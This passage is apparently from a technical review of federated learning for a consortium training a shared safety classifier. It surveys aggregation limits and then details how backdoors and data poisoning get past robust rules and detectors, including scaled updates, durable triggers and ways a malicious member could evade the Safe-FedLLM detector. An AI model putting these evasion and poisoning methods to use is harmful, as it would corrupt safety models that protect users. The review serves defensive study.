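**malicious share < 1 / (2 + B²)**

With B = 0, this is the familiar limit of one half. A group of ten could then withstand four attackers, but only three if B is 1, one if B is 2, and none if B is 3. Below the limit, the guaranteed error is at least G²/(8μ) × f / (k − (2 + B²)f), where f is the number of attackers, k is the number of members, and μ is the curvature of the error surface. For two attackers among ten members, the last fraction is 0.33 when B is 0 and 0.5 when B is 1, and it grows without bound as B² approaches 3.

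The proof uses a dispute that the majority does not settle. One group of f members pulls a parameter strongly toward some value z, another group of f pulls it strongly toward 0, and everyone else pulls it toward 0 too weakly to matter much. One of the two strong groups is malicious, and the coordinator cannot tell which. A rare harm could produce a similar dispute in a safety consortium. If most members have almost no examples of the harm, their updates give little evidence for telling a member that specializes in it from an attacker.

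The limit also appears in practice. Allouah and colleagues trained a simple digit classifier with ten honest members, each holding images of only one digit, and up to nine attackers who reversed their updates. They tried the trimmed mean, Krum, the median and the geometric median, each with an extra averaging step meant to help with differences between members' data. All four failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of the group.

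The group can avoid the lower bound if a single model can fit every honest member's data. G is then zero, and Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the error can shrink toward zero if B and the malicious share are small enough. Large neural networks often come close to this condition. For example, a large classifier could plausibly learn to detect Polish phishing from one member's data and English hate speech from another's. But if two members label the same prompt differently because their policies differ, no shared model can fit both, so G stays above zero. Policy differences are therefore harder to overcome than differences in the content members see.

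### Careless members and members that contribute nothing

Averaging handles scattered mistakes better than consistent ones. Suppose an idealized classifier scores each kind of prompt at the average of the members' labels, where 1 means harmful and 0 means acceptable. If every member flips a random quarter of its labels, harmful prompts score 0.75 and acceptable ones 0.25, so a threshold of 0.5 still separates them. If instead one member always labels a certain scam as acceptable while the others label it correctly, the result depends on how many of the scam's examples that member holds. With a tenth of them, the scam scores 0.9 and the classifier still catches it. With 60%, the scam scores 0.4 and the classifier lets it through. A small member can therefore do serious damage in a category where it supplies most of the examples.

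When training data is limited, even random labeling mistakes hurt performance substantially. Zia and colleagues had each Mastodon server train on only 128 labeled posts and measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and acceptable posts. Servers that trained alone averaged 63 out of 100, and flipping a random quarter of the labels reduced this to about 55. Servers that averaged their models with two similar servers scored 71 with the original labels and about 63 with the flipped ones. Pooling raised scores in both conditions, but flipping labels still lowered them by about eight points.

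*Towards Understanding Quality Challenges of the Federated Learning for Neural Networks* (Eslami Abyane, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) simulated several kinds of carelessness in image classification, with up to half of 100 members affected. Under plain averaging, accuracy fell by less than six points when those members lost three quarters of their images, had unbalanced data or added visual noise. When they labeled images at random, it fell by 39 points on color photographs and 21 on pictures of clothing.

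Consistent confusion between two classes had little effect on these ten-class datasets but noticeably hurt results on brain scans from six medical centers. The scans had only two labels, Alzheimer's and normal, so the confusion affected the whole task. A safety classifier that chooses between "harmful" and "acceptable" could be equally vulnerable.

Plain averaging can work better than robust rules when the problem is wrong labels. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Peng, Li and colleagues trained digit classifiers with ten members, one of which swapped its labels. On a simple classifier, averaging did clearly worse than the robust rules when all members had similar data. Every rule did worse when each member held a different digit, but averaging did best.

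A member that follows the training procedure can do only limited harm with wrong labels. Peng and colleagues compared how far the gradients of mislabeling and honest members can lie from the honest members' mean. When the two distances are similar, a rule that filters by distance removes good information along with the bad. They proved that in this case the plain mean's error is of the same order as the best achievable error, whatever the share of mislabeling members. This favors plain averaging in a consortium that worries only about honest mistakes, but plain averaging gives no protection against model poisoning.

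Stale data act like a mix of correct and wrong labels. The classifier still learns useful patterns from last year's phishing addresses, but if one of them now belongs to a legitimate business, the classifier learns to flag it wrongly. Newer examples can outweigh that error if other members have any. A member may also send a stale update, computed from an earlier version of the model. Averaging reduces its effect, but the update may repeat a correction that the shared model has already received.

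A free-riding member takes the shared model and contributes nothing, for instance by returning it unchanged. Under the plain mean, if one of ten equally weighted members sends an empty update, the round's change shrinks by a tenth. This slows training somewhat but does not push the model in a wrong direction.

Krum can handle the same empty update much worse. Suppose every honest update consists of a shared part of length m and an individual part of length s, and the individual parts point in unrelated directions. The squared distance between two honest updates is then 2s², and between an honest update and the empty one it is m² + s². If honest members differ more than they agree (s > m), the empty update is closer to each honest update than the honest updates are to each other, so Krum selects it and the model does not change. A single lazy member could stall training this way.

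### What the remedies cost

**Bucketing**, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, makes updates more alike before the coordinator applies a robust rule. The coordinator randomly divides the members into small groups, or buckets, averages the updates within each, and applies the rule to the averages. In the experiment without attackers, buckets of two raised the median's accuracy from 80% to 96% and the geometric median's from 83% to 97%. Under the mimic attack, the median's accuracy rose from 64% to 79%, still well below the plain mean's accuracy.

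The drawback is that one attacker contaminates a whole bucket. With ten members in five buckets, two attackers usually spoil two buckets, which the median can withstand. Three attackers land in three different buckets in two thirds of rounds, which gives them a majority of the buckets. Malkani points out that the method is impossible with four members, and that with six it leaves only three buckets and can tolerate only one attacker.

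**Nearest neighbor mixing** replaces each update with the average of the k − f updates closest to it, including itself, where f is the number of attackers. It doesn't group updates at random, but the coordinator has to estimate f. The computation it needs grows with the square of the number of members, but is trivial for ten organizations. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues compared it with bucketing on handwritten digits, using 17 machines with very different data, four of them malicious. The table gives each method's accuracy under the worst of five attacks. Without attackers, ordinary averaging reached 98%.

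| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With neighbor mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |

Neighbor mixing clearly did best, though even its best result was 19 points below training without attackers. The figures somewhat overstate performance, since each is the highest accuracy reached at any point in training. The theory offers little reassurance for small groups. With f attackers among k members, mixing changes a rule's robustness coefficient from κ to at most 8f/(k − f) × (κ + 1). For two attackers among ten members, that bound is 2κ + 2, a weaker guarantee than the rule had without mixing.

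Neither method keeps a lone specialist's contribution from being ignored. If one member sends 1 and nine send 0, buckets of two give one value of 0.5 and four of 0, so the median is still 0. With f = 2, neighbor mixing turns the specialist's 1 into 0.125 and leaves the others at 0, so the median is again 0. Both methods work best when many members differ from one another in many ways, and they do not help much when one member differs from a majority that agrees.

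Trusted examples give the coordinator information that the updates lack. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a form of training that deliberately enlarges the updates of members for whom the model works badly. In the version tested, a member with three times the average error sends an update three times as long as it otherwise would, so a rule that rejects long updates may exclude the members that need help.

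The coordinator keeps 20 labeled examples per class and calculates the update that each class would produce. It then tries to rebuild every member's update as a mixture of these, and rejects an update if the mixture would have to be implausibly large or if no mixture fits. On a news-classification task with ten honest and four malicious members per round, accuracy under the worst of seven attacks was 78%, compared with 64% for the next best method. Across all the tasks, the method rejected at most 9.7% of updates from the honest members with the highest error.

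The guarantee assumes that each class looks the same at every member and that only the proportions differ. A member with a new kind of harmful content would break that assumption, and its update might fit the mixture as badly as an attacker's. *FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) has every member train on a shared batch of examples along with its own data, and excludes members whose models behave abnormally on that batch. Members can therefore have very different private data. But a member that handles the shared batch properly and mislabels only a rare category would probably not be excluded.

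Grouping similar members avoids some of the conflict. In Zia and colleagues' system, each server averages models only with the servers whose trending hashtags overlap most with its own. With two partners per server, this raised macro-F1 for harmful content by 12.7% over training alone, compared with 9.5% for randomly chosen partners.

But grouping also concentrates an attacker's influence. One malicious partner among three equally weighted models has a third of the weight, and an attacker could imitate a target's hashtags to become its partner. Grouping by similarity tends to separate members from those who see different harms and therefore have knowledge they lack.

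**Separate models for separate policies** would remove direct contradictions between labels but make each group smaller. If ten members split into groups of six and four, a single attacker's share rises from 10% to 17% or 25%. The Mastodon results suggest that a split is unnecessary when members differ only in strictness. Zia and colleagues had half of the servers label a post harmful only if its Perspective score was above 0.8, while the others kept a threshold of 0.5. Macro-F1 for the others fell by 2.7%, which was not statistically significant. Members that differ only in strictness could share one scoring model and each choose their own cutoff.

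When a quarter of the servers applied the opposite policy, reversing every label, macro-F1 for the rest fell by 8.2% but stayed above what they achieved by training alone. When half did, pooling was worse than training alone. Zia and colleagues call honest disagreement on this scale unlikely, but a malicious server could also reverse its labels, and its updates would look the same as those of a server that honestly disagreed.

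## How do backdoors get past robust aggregation?

Robust aggregation rules limit how far a minority of members can change the shared model. Making the model worse overall requires a large change, or a steady push that outweighs the honest members' data. A backdoor can require a much smaller change, because the attacker only wants to alter the model's answers on inputs that contain the trigger.

Ordinary accuracy stays intact because the attacker trains on correctly labeled examples as well as poisoned ones. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) put 20 poisoned images in each batch of 64. They point out that large neural networks have room to learn both the main task and the backdoor. The update can also look normal, since much of it comes from the same training that honest members do.

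Honest members' gradients normally stop the drift that a small repeated push causes, but they barely affect how the model responds to a backdoor's trigger, because honest examples do not contain it. If nothing counters it, a push of 0.01 in each round adds up to 3 after 300 rounds.

A neural network processes a backdoor's trigger with the same parameters it uses for everything else. Honest members' values for those parameters vary, so attackers can shift the median a little in every round. If the backdoor relied on a parameter that nothing else used, the median would block it, just as it discards what a single member has learned about a rare harm.

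Theoretical results also suggest that backdoors will be hard to rule out. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) proved that, under mild conditions, if small changes to an input can fool a network, some limited change to its parameters will plant a backdoor. They also proved that checking whether a network gives the right answer on every possible input is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in all cases. These are worst-case results, so a coordinator might still find a particular backdoor in a particular classifier.

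### Scaled updates

The earliest attacks on federated learning exploited plain averaging. An attacker whose update has a tenth of the weight can send it at ten times the normal size, so that averaging brings it back to full strength. Late in training, honest updates are small and mostly cancel each other out, so the new shared model is almost exactly the one the attacker wanted. Bagdasaryan and colleagues called this "model replacement".

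In one test, 100 members trained a classifier of small color photographs, with ten members taking part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label cars with certain natural features, such as a racing stripe, as birds. A single scaled-up malicious update raised the attack success rate to almost 100% without affecting ordinary accuracy. Poisoned data alone could not do this in one round. Over many rounds, an attacker who controlled 1% of the members and scaled their updates did as well as one who controlled 20% and only poisoned their data. In another test, on a model that predicts the next word of a Reddit post, one scaled update planted ten backdoors. Each worked at least 90% of the time, and ordinary accuracy fell by less than 1%.

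Scaled updates are unusually long, so a coordinator that clips them can weaken the attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the attacker's training for anything the coordinator's detector would flag as abnormal. Honest members' updates varied so much that the resulting malicious ones did not stand out. Replacing a common word in the trigger sentence with a rarer one also halved the length of the update needed, from 53.3 to 26.7. In a safety classifier, a backdoor triggered by an odd phrase would probably be easier to hide than one triggered by an everyday phrase.

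Krum made the attack easier. It selects one participant's update and discards the rest, so an attacker doesn't need to scale a malicious update. The update only has to be the most central one, which is easier because honest updates scatter widely around the current model. In rounds with 1,000 participants, Krum was likely to select a malicious update even when the attacker controlled only a tiny fraction of the participants.

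### Shifts within honest variation

The attack in *A Little Is Enough* avoids extreme values, and its backdoor version shows that a robust rule can be less effective than plain averaging. In the test, 12 of 51 machines were malicious, and the trigger was a bright square in the corner of a photograph. The attackers kept every parameter within 0.2 standard deviations of the estimated mean for the honest machines. The attack success rate was 7.3% under plain averaging, 80.7% under the trimmed mean, 84.3% under Bulyan and 95.1% under Krum.

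The trimmed mean in this experiment kept the 27 values closest to the median for each parameter. If all 12 malicious values were among them, the attackers' share of the averaged values rose from 24% to 44%. Plain averaging also kept the honest values far from the median, which diluted the attack.

The backdoor lowered ordinary accuracy on photographs from 59.6% to between 51.9% and 55.6% under the three robust rules. A coordinator training a new model might not know what accuracy to expect, and so might not notice the drop. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell by less than one point under the same rules, and the backdoor worked on almost every image. But plain averaging doesn't solve the problem, since a stronger version of the attack reached 100% success against it on the digits.

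### Inputs that honest members rarely see

Wang and colleagues chose natural inputs that were almost absent from honest members' data, so that nobody's examples would contradict the false labels. They taught a photograph classifier to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and a sentiment classifier to label positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

The attack weakened when honest members held some of the same inputs with correct labels, because their training partly erased the backdoor. It was still fairly strong when honest members held half of those inputs. A safety consortium would therefore be most exposed to backdoors involving new or unusual harms that few members have seen.

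Whether attackers got past the defenses depended on what they could change. Those who only poisoned their data got past norm clipping and the geometric median, but usually not Krum. Multi-Krum stopped them on photographs but not on tweets. Attackers who also controlled the training procedure kept their models close to the shared one and, with careful tuning, got past every defense tested.

When Krum blocked the backdoor, it did so by rejecting unfamiliar information from everyone, including honest members. In one test, Wang and colleagues gave correctly labeled images of Southwest planes to ten honest members, and Krum never selected an update from any of them or from the attacker. In another, an honest member held 588 extra images of a different airline's planes. Krum excluded that member too, and the shared model classified those images poorly.

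### Split, lasting and optimized triggers

Several attackers can divide a trigger among themselves. Each trains on one piece, such as one of four small marks, and the backdoor responds to the complete set. This exploits the way most rules examine members' updates separately, since each piece leaves a fainter trace than the whole. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) reports that split triggers were much more successful than whole ones in the original experiments, including against robust rules.

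A backdoor tends to fade once the attacker leaves, because later honest updates overwrite the parameters that hold it. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that makes backdoors last longer. Most of the change in an honest update falls on a small share of the parameters, so the attack avoids those and changes the others. In a next-word model, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 50% for 67 rounds after the attack ended, compared with 11 for an ordinary backdoor. The coordinator clipped long updates throughout, but this did not stop the attack, because clipping shortens an update without changing its direction.

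In *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022) had the attacker simulate several future rounds of honest training and choose an update that would survive them. With 100 malicious contributions out of 20,000, the backdoor still worked 60% of the time at the end of training, compared with 20% for the older method. Wen and colleagues designed the attack for systems that use only norm clipping, and report that it does not break other defenses.

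A durable backdoor matters less to a malicious organization than to an attacker using a hacked phone, because the organization can renew its backdoor in every round. Durability would matter after the consortium expelled the organization. Continued training by the remaining members might remove an ordinary backdoor fairly quickly, but a durable one could persist in the products they release in the meantime.

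The most effective family of attacks adapts the trigger to the model. The attacker searches for a pattern that already pushes the current shared model toward the desired answer, then poisons the training to strengthen the effect. For example, A3FL optimizes a small patch, and IBA trains a separate network to generate alterations to the input. Because the trigger uses features the model has already learned from honest training, the malicious update doesn't need to change the model as much. An aggregation rule that examines only updates cannot stop the part of the effect that comes from the trigger.

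### The BackFed comparison

Researchers tested these attacks with different data, numbers of attackers and ways of choosing participants, so their figures are hard to compare. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) ran the attacks under common conditions and also found mistakes in earlier code. For example, the official version of A3FL allowed impossible pixel values, and correcting this made the attack much weaker.

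Their main experiment used the same collection of color photographs as Bagdasaryan and colleagues, divided unevenly among 100 members. Ten members were malicious, and the coordinator picked ten of the 100 at random for each round. After the model finished its normal training, the attack ran for 300 rounds. Malicious members poisoned 20 of every 64 examples and did not share their data. In a separate test, they sent scaled updates in one round only. The table gives average attack success rates in percent. For the repeated attacks, the averages cover the last 30 rounds.

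| Rule | Fixed trigger | Split trigger | Rare inputs | A3FL | IBA | Scaled, one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 58.2 | 37.8 | 46.6 | 96.9 | 100 | 99.4 |
| Median | 59.5 | 16.2 | 50.7 | 98.9 | 100 | 49.8 |
| Geometric median | 81.0 | 61.6 | 54.0 | 99.4 | 100 | 23.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 42.3 | 57.3 | 100 | 100 | 0.8 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 1.8 | 32.5 | 31.9 | 100 | 75.8 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 9.5 | 46.8 | 90.0 | 100 | 0.0 |
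| FoolsGold | 86.5 | 22.6 | 14.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3 | 23.4 | 2.8 | 64.5 | 60.8 | 0.0 |

FoolsGold gives less weight to members whose updates resemble one another. The robust learning rate reverses the change to any parameter when too few members agree on its direction. The robust learning rate was the only rule that kept IBA's average success rate below 100%, but its results varied widely between rounds. Under each of the five repeated attacks, the success rate reached 100% in at least one round. A consortium releases the model from a particular round, so a low average would not protect it if the attack succeeded in that round.

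IBA's trigger fooled the model up to 60% of the time before any malicious member had sent an update. Part of its 100% success rate therefore comes from attacking the finished classifier, which an outsider could attempt without joining the consortium.

Split triggers did worse than whole ones under most rules, contrary to the original findings. Dao and colleagues explain that the original experiments had all the attackers take part in the same rounds. With random selection, the pieces arrive at different times and don't reinforce one another. When Dao and colleagues restored the original conditions, split triggers became more effective and lasted longer. Members of a consortium normally take part in every round, so two malicious organizations could submit their pieces together, unlike attackers using randomly selected phones.

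The backdoors also faded at different speeds. After the attack stopped, the fixed trigger stayed above 50% success for 263 rounds under plain averaging, 20 under the trimmed mean and 6 under the median. A larger step size at the coordinator let the attacker plant the backdoor faster, but also let honest updates erase it faster afterwards. Neurotoxin was less durable when the attackers held different data, because each then targeted a different set of parameters that honest updates change little.

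### Why the best defense depends on the attack

A scaled update contains extreme values, which the trimmed mean discards and norm clipping shrinks, so both rules made the one-round attack almost ineffective. In the repeated attack, each malicious update is close to normal in size, so clipping barely changes it. Trimming may help the attacker. If one of ten members is malicious and its value lies near the middle, discarding two values from each end raises its weight in the average from a tenth to a sixth. This probably explains part of the increase from 58.2% under plain averaging to 82.6% under the trimmed mean.

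Krum compares whole updates instead of individual parameters. A member that trains on a fixed trigger learns something that nobody else is learning, which tends to move its update away from the others, so Krum passes it over. But when Krum chooses a malicious update, no honest updates are included to dilute it. Dao and colleagues attribute Krum's failure against the one-round attack to the scaled updates being far from the honest ones but close to each other, which made them look like agreement among members.

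The ranking also depends on the data. Dao and colleagues repeated the tests on handwritten characters from 3,550 writers, 30 of whom took part in each round. Under Krum, the fixed trigger succeeded 0.2% of the time and the one-round attack 0.6%, but the rare-input attack succeeded 96.5% of the time, slightly more than under plain averaging. Split triggers failed almost completely under every rule. The median reduced the fixed trigger's success rate from 65.2% to 26.4%, though it had not helped against that trigger on photographs.

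A coordinator must choose a rule before knowing which attack to expect, and an attacker who learns the rule can tailor an attack to it. A good result against one attack is therefore weak evidence of security. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026) reaches a similar view in a study of network intrusion detection with ten members, up to two of them malicious. It reports that robust rules are designed for general damage and degrade under strong backdoors, and that fixed defenses help only against small triggers. It also criticizes earlier evaluations for using filters built with knowledge of the attacker's trigger.

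Some of the rules lower accuracy even without an attacker. On the handwriting task, plain averaging reached 74.8% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for norm clipping, 70.8% for the trimmed mean, 68.9% for the geometric median, 68.2% for Krum and 54.1% for the median. The robust learning rate reached only 27.9% and FoolsGold 10.2%, so it has little practical value that some attacks on this task rarely succeeded against them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found a smaller but still substantial drop in next-word prediction, where the median lowered accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2%.

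### Detecting malicious updates

A coordinator can also try to identify malicious updates and leave them out before averaging. Dao and colleagues tested six detectors. FLAME and DeepSight group updates by similarity, while FLDetector predicts each member's next update from its history and flags surprises. BackdoorIndicator adds an artificial task to the shared model and checks how members' training affects it. Precision is the share of flagged updates that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious updates that the detector flags. These are the results, in percent, for the fixed trigger on photographs:

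| Detector | Precision | Recall | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 4.1 | 11.5 | 84.2 |
| DeepSight | 6.7 | 10.4 | 68.2 |
| RFLBAT | 26.3 | 36.2 | 39.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0 | 83.0 | 12.2 |
| BackdoorIndicator | 10.7 | 66.6 | 81.6 |
| FLDetector | 40.0 | 20.0 | 51.9 |

In rounds that included an attacker, about 15% of the updates were malicious on average, so flagging updates at random would give a precision of roughly 15%. FLAME, DeepSight and BackdoorIndicator had lower precision. FLAME removed many honest updates and kept most of the malicious ones, and the backdoor became more successful than with no defense.

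Multi-Krum did best, but Dao and colleagues gave it the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real coordinator would have to guess. Multi-Krum's precision and recall are equal because it removed exactly that many updates.

Catching most malicious updates did not always stop the attack. Against IBA, Multi-Krum had a precision and recall of 82%, but the attack still succeeded 100% of the time, as it did with every other detector. The few malicious updates that got through, together with the trigger's own effect on the model, were enough for the attack to succeed.

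The ranking changed again on handwriting. DeepSight found 94% of the malicious updates in the fixed-trigger attack with 58% precision, while Multi-Krum scored 26% on both measures. In rounds without an attacker, DeepSight also flagged about a quarter of honest updates, and BackdoorIndicator flagged 99%. In a consortium of ten, a false alarm rate of a quarter would exclude two or three honest organizations in a typical round.

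### Evidence from language tasks

Most of these figures come from tests on images. Dao and colleagues also tested scaled updates on two language tasks, next-word prediction on Reddit posts and sentiment classification of tweets, again with 10% of members malicious. The trigger was a fixed phrase or sentence. The attack success rate exceeded 95% on both tasks and stayed there for the 200 rounds after the attack. Accuracy on ordinary tweets dropped by more than three percentage points when the attack began but then recovered. These tests show that small language models are vulnerable, but neither model was a safety classifier, and the tests used only plain averaging, so they don't show whether the robust rules would have helped.

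### Attackers who never communicate

Many attacks on robust rules assume that the malicious members share information and send matching updates. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) argue in *XFED* that this is unrealistic among organizations, because an attacker would have to breach several well-defended networks and coordinate them unnoticed. Their own attack doesn't require compromised members to communicate with each other, see anyone else's update, or know which rule the coordinator uses.

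XFED uses the sequence of shared models, which every member receives. Each attacker estimates the size of a typical accepted update from the change between rounds, then decides how far it can push against the direction of honest training without standing out. The attackers all have the same aim, so their separate updates reinforce each other.

XFED lowers a model's overall accuracy and does not plant a backdoor. In a test on photographs with 50 organizations, 20% of them malicious, it lowered accuracy by 77 percentage points under plain averaging, 51 under the trimmed mean, 26 under the median and 22 under Multi-Krum. FLTrust, which compares updates with one computed from the coordinator's own trusted examples, limited the loss to nine points. Mouri and colleagues recommend FLTrust where trusted examples are available, and otherwise Multi-Krum if fewer than 20% of organizations are malicious.

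Members would probably notice losses of this size, but XFED weakens the argument that a small consortium is safe because its members would never conspire. A compromised software update from a common supplier could turn two of ten organizations into attackers without either knowing about the other.

Poisoned data can also be spread across many members. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) studied language models that members jointly train to follow instructions. Krum and FreqFed, a filter that analyzes frequency patterns in updates, kept the attack success rate near zero while clean members were in the majority. Both failed when many members each held a few poisoned examples, because no update then looked unusual. Honest companies could cause the same problem by collecting jailbreak prompts from the same poisoned public source.

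## Do the defenses work when the shared model is a safety model?

The standard robust rules gave little protection in the few published tests that resemble pooled safety training. Most of those tests used chat models, which have to refuse harmful requests rather than label them, so a defense that failed there might still work on a classifier.

### Chat models trained on harmful answers

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, had ten members jointly train Llama 2 7B, an open language model from Meta, to follow instructions. Seven honest members trained on conversations between people and chatbots from LMSYS-Chat, a public collection. Three malicious members trained on harmful requests and compliant answers from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. Each member had 500 examples. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added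 parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. In each of 100 rounds, the coordinator picked three members at random, and each of them trained for ten steps and sent back a LoRA update.

The attack was pure data poisoning and used no trigger, so the finished model complied with harmful requests from anyone.

Ye and colleagues measured safety by giving the finished model the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. MD-Judge, a language model trained for the purpose, judged whether each answer was safe. Without an attack, 66.2% of the answers were safe. With the attack, this fell to 26.0% under plain averaging. The robust rules gave similar results, with 23.9% for the median, 26.4% for the trimmed mean and 27.9% for Krum. Krum's advantage over plain averaging is ten answers out of 520, which could easily be chance. Ye and colleagues repeated the test with other honest conversations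 and with harmful answers generated by a language model. Across all four combinations, no robust rule beat plain averaging by more than 5.4 percentage points. Retraining the finished model on 1,000 generated examples of safe and helpful answers worked much better, raising the share of safe answers from 26.0% to 84.2%.

The attack lowered helpfulness only slightly, from 4.19 to 4.14 on a ten-point scale, so a consortium that checked only helpfulness would have missed it. But anyone who tried a few dozen harmful requests would have noticed it, so this attack is easier to discover than a backdoor.

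Ye and colleagues attribute the failure of the robust rules to the similarity between honest and malicious updates. Honest members teach the model to answer ordinary requests directly and in detail, and malicious members teach it to answer harmful requests in that style, which changes the parameters in much the same way. The researchers measured the cosine similarity (how closely two updates point in the same direction) of every pair of updates from six honest and four malicious members. The malicious members did not form a visible group, and Krum wrongly excluded two honest ones.

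The random choice of three members per round also helped the attackers. There are 120 ways to choose three members from ten, and in 22 of them (18%) at least two of the three are malicious. The attackers would therefore have a majority in about 18 of the 100 rounds, which is enough to defeat any majority rule. Krum's guarantee does not apply even with a single attacker, because it needs at least five updates and each round has only three.

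In another 63 of the 120 draws, exactly one of the three members is malicious. With one attacker among three members, the median can filter out extreme values, but these attackers don't send any. If a malicious update looks like an honest one, its value for a given parameter is as likely to be the middle one as either of the other two. The median is then the attacker's value for about a third of the parameters, so the attacker has roughly the same influence as under plain averaging. Krum would select the malicious update about a third of the time. This may be why the robust rules scored so close to plain averaging.

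If all ten members took part in every round, the three attackers would be within the formal limits of the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, but their updates would be no easier to tell apart from honest ones. With the same share of attackers, Krum scored 10.8% in a group of 50 members and 14.0% in a group of 100. Plain averaging scored 11.4% and 9.4%, and the score without an attack was about 55%.

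The rules at least did little harm to safety in a test without attackers, where the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all scored within two points of plain averaging.

### A detector trained on known attacks

In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, again with three members taking part in each round. Both models were just as vulnerable. When only two of the ten members were malicious, the share of safe answers from Llama 3.1 fell from 75.8% to 20.8%.

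Their defense is a detector that learns from examples of malicious updates. The coordinator builds it before pooled training begins:

1. It simulates the training with half of the members malicious, and records the updates from the first ten rounds along with who sent them.
2. From each update it keeps only some of the LoRA parameters in the model's first layer. It scales them to a total length of 1, so that only their direction matters.
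3. It fits a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns these numbers into a probability that the sender is malicious.

The formula is

**probability of malice = σ(a · x + c)**

where x is the scaled update, a is a list of learned weights (one for each number in x), c is a learned constant, and σ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The detector flags an update if the probability is 0.8 or higher.

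During the real training, the coordinator uses the detector's results to reduce the weight of suspicious members. Tao and colleagues tried three versions. The "step-level" version examines a member's parameters after every training step, and the "client-level" version examines only the final update of each round. In the "shadow-level" version, each member also trains a second set of LoRA parameters that never enters the shared model and exists only for inspection. The weight of a member in this version is

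**weight = (1 − share of steps flagged)⁷**

and the coordinator multiplies it by the member's number of examples before averaging. With ten steps per round, one flagged step cuts a member's weight to 0.48, and five flagged steps cut it to 0.008. If the average weight of the chosen members is below 0.2, the coordinator skips the round. That rule deals with rounds in which most of the chosen members are malicious.

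The table gives the percentage of answers that MD-Judge rated safe when three of ten members were malicious. All figures are for LMSYS-Chat conversations and BeaverTails attacks. DnC finds the direction in which updates vary most and removes the members whose updates are most extreme along it.

| Defense | Llama 2 7B (Ye and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B (Tao and colleagues) | Qwen 2.5 7B (Tao and colleagues) |
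|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.2 | 75.8 | 96.2 |
| Plain mean | 26.0 | 14.8 | 44.2 |
| Median | 23.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Trimmed mean | 26.4 | 11.4 | 43.5 |
| Krum | 27.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Multi-Krum | not tested | 20.6 | 59.0 |
| FoolsGold | 25.0 | 18.1 | 61.0 |
| DnC | 25.4 | 16.9 | 67.1 |
| FLAME | not tested | 18.5 | 61.2 |
| Detector, step-level | not tested | 76.4 | 58.5 |
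| Detector, client-level | not tested | 66.0 | 56.7 |
| Detector, shadow-level | not tested | 77.1 | 96.9 |

The shadow-level detector completely undid the attack on both models. On Llama 3.1, it caught every malicious update in this test and flagged no honest ones. The client-level version also caught every malicious update but flagged 7.5% of the honest ones.

The older rules worked better on some models than on others. Several helped noticeably on Qwen, where DnC raised the score by 23 points but still left it 29 points below the score without an attack. Two of the three detector versions did slightly worse than Multi-Krum on Qwen in this test. They did much better against generated harmful answers, where the step-level version scored 92.1% and Multi-Krum 60.6%.

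The shadow-level detector still worked when half of the members were malicious: 75.4% of Llama 3.1's answers were safe. Rules that only compare updates fail at that point, but the detector also uses the labeled examples from the simulation.

### Why the detector finds a difference that Ye and colleagues did not

Ye and colleagues compared whole updates with one another, without labels. Tao and colleagues gave their detector labels identifying the malicious updates, and it searched for any combination of parameters that separated them from the rest.

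For example, suppose every update has length 1, and that along one direction honest training contributes +0.2 and malicious training −0.2. This raises the cosine similarity of two updates from the same side by 0.04 and lowers that of two updates from opposite sides by 0.04. Ordinary differences in subject and style could easily change the similarity by more, so the malicious members would not stand out as a group. But a detector that has learned the right direction measures only the +0.2 or −0.2, so it can separate the two sides cleanly.

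Timing may also matter. Ye and colleagues compared updates in the final round, round 100. Tao and colleagues trained their detector on the first ten rounds, and the precision of its step-level and client-level versions fell steadily after that, because updates change in character as the shared model changes.

The detector could be recognizing the style of a dataset instead of the harm in it. In the experiments, all the honest data came from two collections of chatbot conversations, and all the malicious data came from BeaverTails or from one set of generated answers. The detector was trained on different examples from the same four sources. It might therefore flag an honest member with unusual data, such as a child-safety hotline, and miss an attacker whose harmful answers are written in an unfamiliar style.

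Tao and colleagues report no test against attackers who adapt to the detector, and the detector's design gives such attackers some obvious ways to evade it. The step-level and client-level versions stop updating members' weights after round 20, to avoid the loss of precision in later rounds. A member could behave well for 20 rounds and then attack while keeping the weight it had earned. The shadow-level version keeps checking, but it inspects a second set of parameters that the member itself trains, and the method as described does not verify that the member trained both sets on the same data. A malicious member could train the inspected set on honest examples and the real one on harmful ones.

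The method also requires all members to start from the same random LoRA values that the coordinator used in its simulation, and each base model needs its own detector. A consortium could probably arrange both.

### When every member's data contains some harm

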